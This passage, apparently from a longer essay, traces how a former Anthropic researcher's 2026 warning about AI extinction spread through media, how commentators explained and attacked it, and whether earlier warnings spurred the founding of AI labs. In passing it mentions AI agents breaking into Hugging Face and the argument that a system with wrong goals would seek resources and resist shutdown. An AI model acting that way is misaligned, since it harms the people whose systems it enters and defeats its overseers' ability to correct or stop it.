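The AI safety community's contacts gave Coxon, who was unknown, his first audience, but they did so through X, a newspaper and a podcast. People in AI safety, including Kokotajlo, were sharing his first post within minutes. Lambert points out that Coxon had also arranged an exclusive with The Wall Street Journal, and that Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day. Lambert suspects that Coxon had asked advocacy groups for help that morning. He calls this opportunistic media coordination, not a mass political campaign, and thinks nobody involved expected the thread to spread so far.

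Contacts cannot explain the size of the response, because the people who gave earlier warnings had contacts too. Lambert compares those warnings to matches struck on damp ground, since they got some attention within the community and then faded. By September 2026, the Hugging Face break-in and AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, had made people outside the community more receptive. Leike's resignation supports Lambert's view. Leike was far better known in 2024 than Coxon was in 2026 and gave a similar reason for leaving, but he drew about one twenty-eighth of the views. *AI 2027* also appeared between the two resignations, so writers may have helped make people more receptive, but the break-in by AI agents is the simpler explanation.

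#### How people explained it

Coxon said on television, in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill* (2026), that AI development "doesn't look that different" from *The Terminator* or other science fiction. Viewers who had never heard of LessWrong could follow the comparison immediately, although it does not explain why a real system would turn on anyone.

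In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of claims about AI, objected to CNN's coverage. He separated what Coxon could know, such as what people at the two labs believed, from speculation outside Coxon's expertise, and complained that the media too rarely do the same. The distinction is useful because 173 million views of a sincere belief are not evidence that it is true.

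In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), the software engineer Ian Duncan explained the warning about AI by describing the people behind it. He wrote that the loudest voices belonged to a 25-year-old internet subculture. He described its winter ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025, where nearly 500 people, some of them employed at organisations trying to build or contain AI, listened to a choir as the chandeliers dimmed one by one. He argued that the subculture's members have friendships, love affairs and funding ties throughout the institutions that now ask for the public's trust.

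| Account | Main explanation of the warning |
|---|---|
| CBS News | AI looks increasingly like science fiction |
| ChinaTechNews | Coxon's life, with a comparison to Robert Oppenheimer |
| Lambert | A frightening message after months of alarming events |
| Marcus | Inside knowledge mixed with speculation |
| Duncan | The beliefs and ties of a subculture |
| Goertzel | A media plan by effective altruists |

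These explanations are mostly about Coxon, his friends or the public mood. A reader could know all of them and still not know why a system with the wrong goals would seek resources or resist shutdown, the part of the argument that the essays and scenarios explain best.

Duncan's essay links to a newsletter post by Mowshowitz about the resignation to support its statement that more than two dozen members of Congress had called for action. Two days later the Chinese technology site Huxiu published a translation, *性、AI与末日浩劫* (2026) ("Sex, AI and the apocalypse"), which repeats the figure. A fact Mowshowitz had collected reached Chinese technology readers through an engineer's blog within ten days of the resignation, much as the two-step flow predicts.

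Huxiu reported the warning itself less accurately. It says Coxon's colleagues believe that AI could kill everyone by the end of the *century*, not the decade, which moves the danger from the readers' near future to their grandchildren's lifetimes. Huxiu's summary also emphasizes institutions, concluding that those who assess AI and those they assess belong to one circle of 40 or 50 acquaintances, and that governments need compulsory declarations of interest and independent checks.

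#### The backlash

President Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". Elon Musk called the episode a psy-op, and China dismissed it as fearmongering. The critics attacked Coxon's associations at least as much as his reasoning. Marcus, who thinks Coxon is wrong about extinction, pointed to false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and to a widely shared thread that called him a Democratic operative without real evidence.

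Coxon's background made this easier. Hinton had spent his career in universities and at Google, so nobody could plausibly trace his warning to a shared house in London. Coxon knew the AI risk argument from the community's books and from friends in it, so critics could present a sincere belief as the group's doctrine. The claim that the ideas stayed in one subculture is therefore partly right, even about a warning that reached people outside it. Millions of people heard about the risk of extinction and about an odd subculture in the same week, and those who disliked the subculture had a reason not to examine the argument.

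### Did the warnings start the race?

Landau-Taylor published his essay in Palladium Magazine in January 2025. The warners taught people that superintelligence was achievable and immensely powerful, he argues, and ambitious people responded by trying to build it. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) had already accused people who warn of extinction of being among the industry's biggest champions. Landau-Taylor adds a history:

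- **DeepMind.** Its first investor, Peter Thiel, was a donor to Yudkowsky's institute and met one of the company's founders at an event the institute held. Jaan Tallinn, a leading funder of rationalist projects, also invested early.
- **OpenAI.** Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, and helped to found OpenAI months later. Open Philanthropy gave the company $30 million in 2017.
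- **Anthropic.** Its founders left OpenAI in 2021 and gave concerns about alignment as their reason. Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, soon invested $500 million.

Leading effective altruists also invited the labs to recruit at their conferences from 2015 until about 2022. According to Landau-Taylor, the result was no surprise. In 2013 he asked two prominent rationalists, including the head of Yudkowsky's institute at the time, why publicity about AI would help when it might inspire people to build it faster. He recalls that both knew the objection and thought it plausible, but neither gave him a reason to expect more good than harm.

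The history is good evidence that the warnings influenced who founded these companies and why, but weaker evidence that AI would otherwise have come much later. Researchers and money were already moving towards AI. Sutskever had co-written the 2012 paper on image recognition that persuaded much of the industry to take neural networks seriously, and Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for its own commercial reasons.

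All three companies existed by 2021, before most of the newsletter writers took up AI as a regular subject. So Landau-Taylor's history implicates Yudkowsky, Bostrom, their donors and the older blogs, not the writers who later explained AI risk on Substack.

His prediction about governments does apply to the newer writers. He expects officials who come to believe in superintelligence to develop it for military purposes, as the United States has done with other powerful technologies, rather than halt it. Aschenbrenner's call for a government project fits this prediction well, and so do the readers who took *AI 2027* as a warning about Chinese competition. In both cases, the belief that AI would be powerful spread more easily than the belief that nobody could control it.

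When someone posted an excerpt on LessWrong, many readers disliked the essay's tone, though one called it the best sociological account of the movement's past decade they had seen. Several thought the writer had misunderstood why people want to slow AI down. He assumes they are waiting for wiser institutions and replies that American institutions are getting worse. These readers answered that most people who want a slowdown want time for technical research on alignment, which accumulates whoever is in office. Another reader said that most policy groups in the field don't seek a pause and work on things like transparency and international agreements.

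In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the essay *the failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, a commenter gave another reason for delay: if AI is dangerous, it will probably cause damage short of extinction first, and slower development gives people more time to learn from each accident. OpenAI's two pauses after the Hugging Face break-in are an example of such learning, although a company can also pause briefly and then carry on much as before.

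Landau-Taylor also argued that there was no particular reason to expect superintelligence soon. AI's progress since then has badly weakened that argument, but his account of the labs' origins doesn't depend on it. If anything, that progress makes the question of who encouraged the labs more serious.

Some people in the community had acted on Landau-Taylor's worry long before he published it. One LessWrong reader wrote that they had avoided posting about AI for this reason and talked to people privately instead. They said this might not have achieved much, but at least it had not helped create OpenAI. Others kept quiet in 2022 partly because they feared doing harm. For some, then, the insularity that critics complain about was a deliberate precaution against the result Landau-Taylor describes.

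The field stayed quiet as a precaution, but this did not prevent the labs from forming. According to Transformer, the silence also left a gap that industry lobbyists and populist politicians filled. Yudkowsky and Soares long treated mass persuasion as a distraction but have since turned to it. In February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders at their institute's offices in Berkeley, and seven months later Sanders was among the politicians who responded to Coxon's thread.
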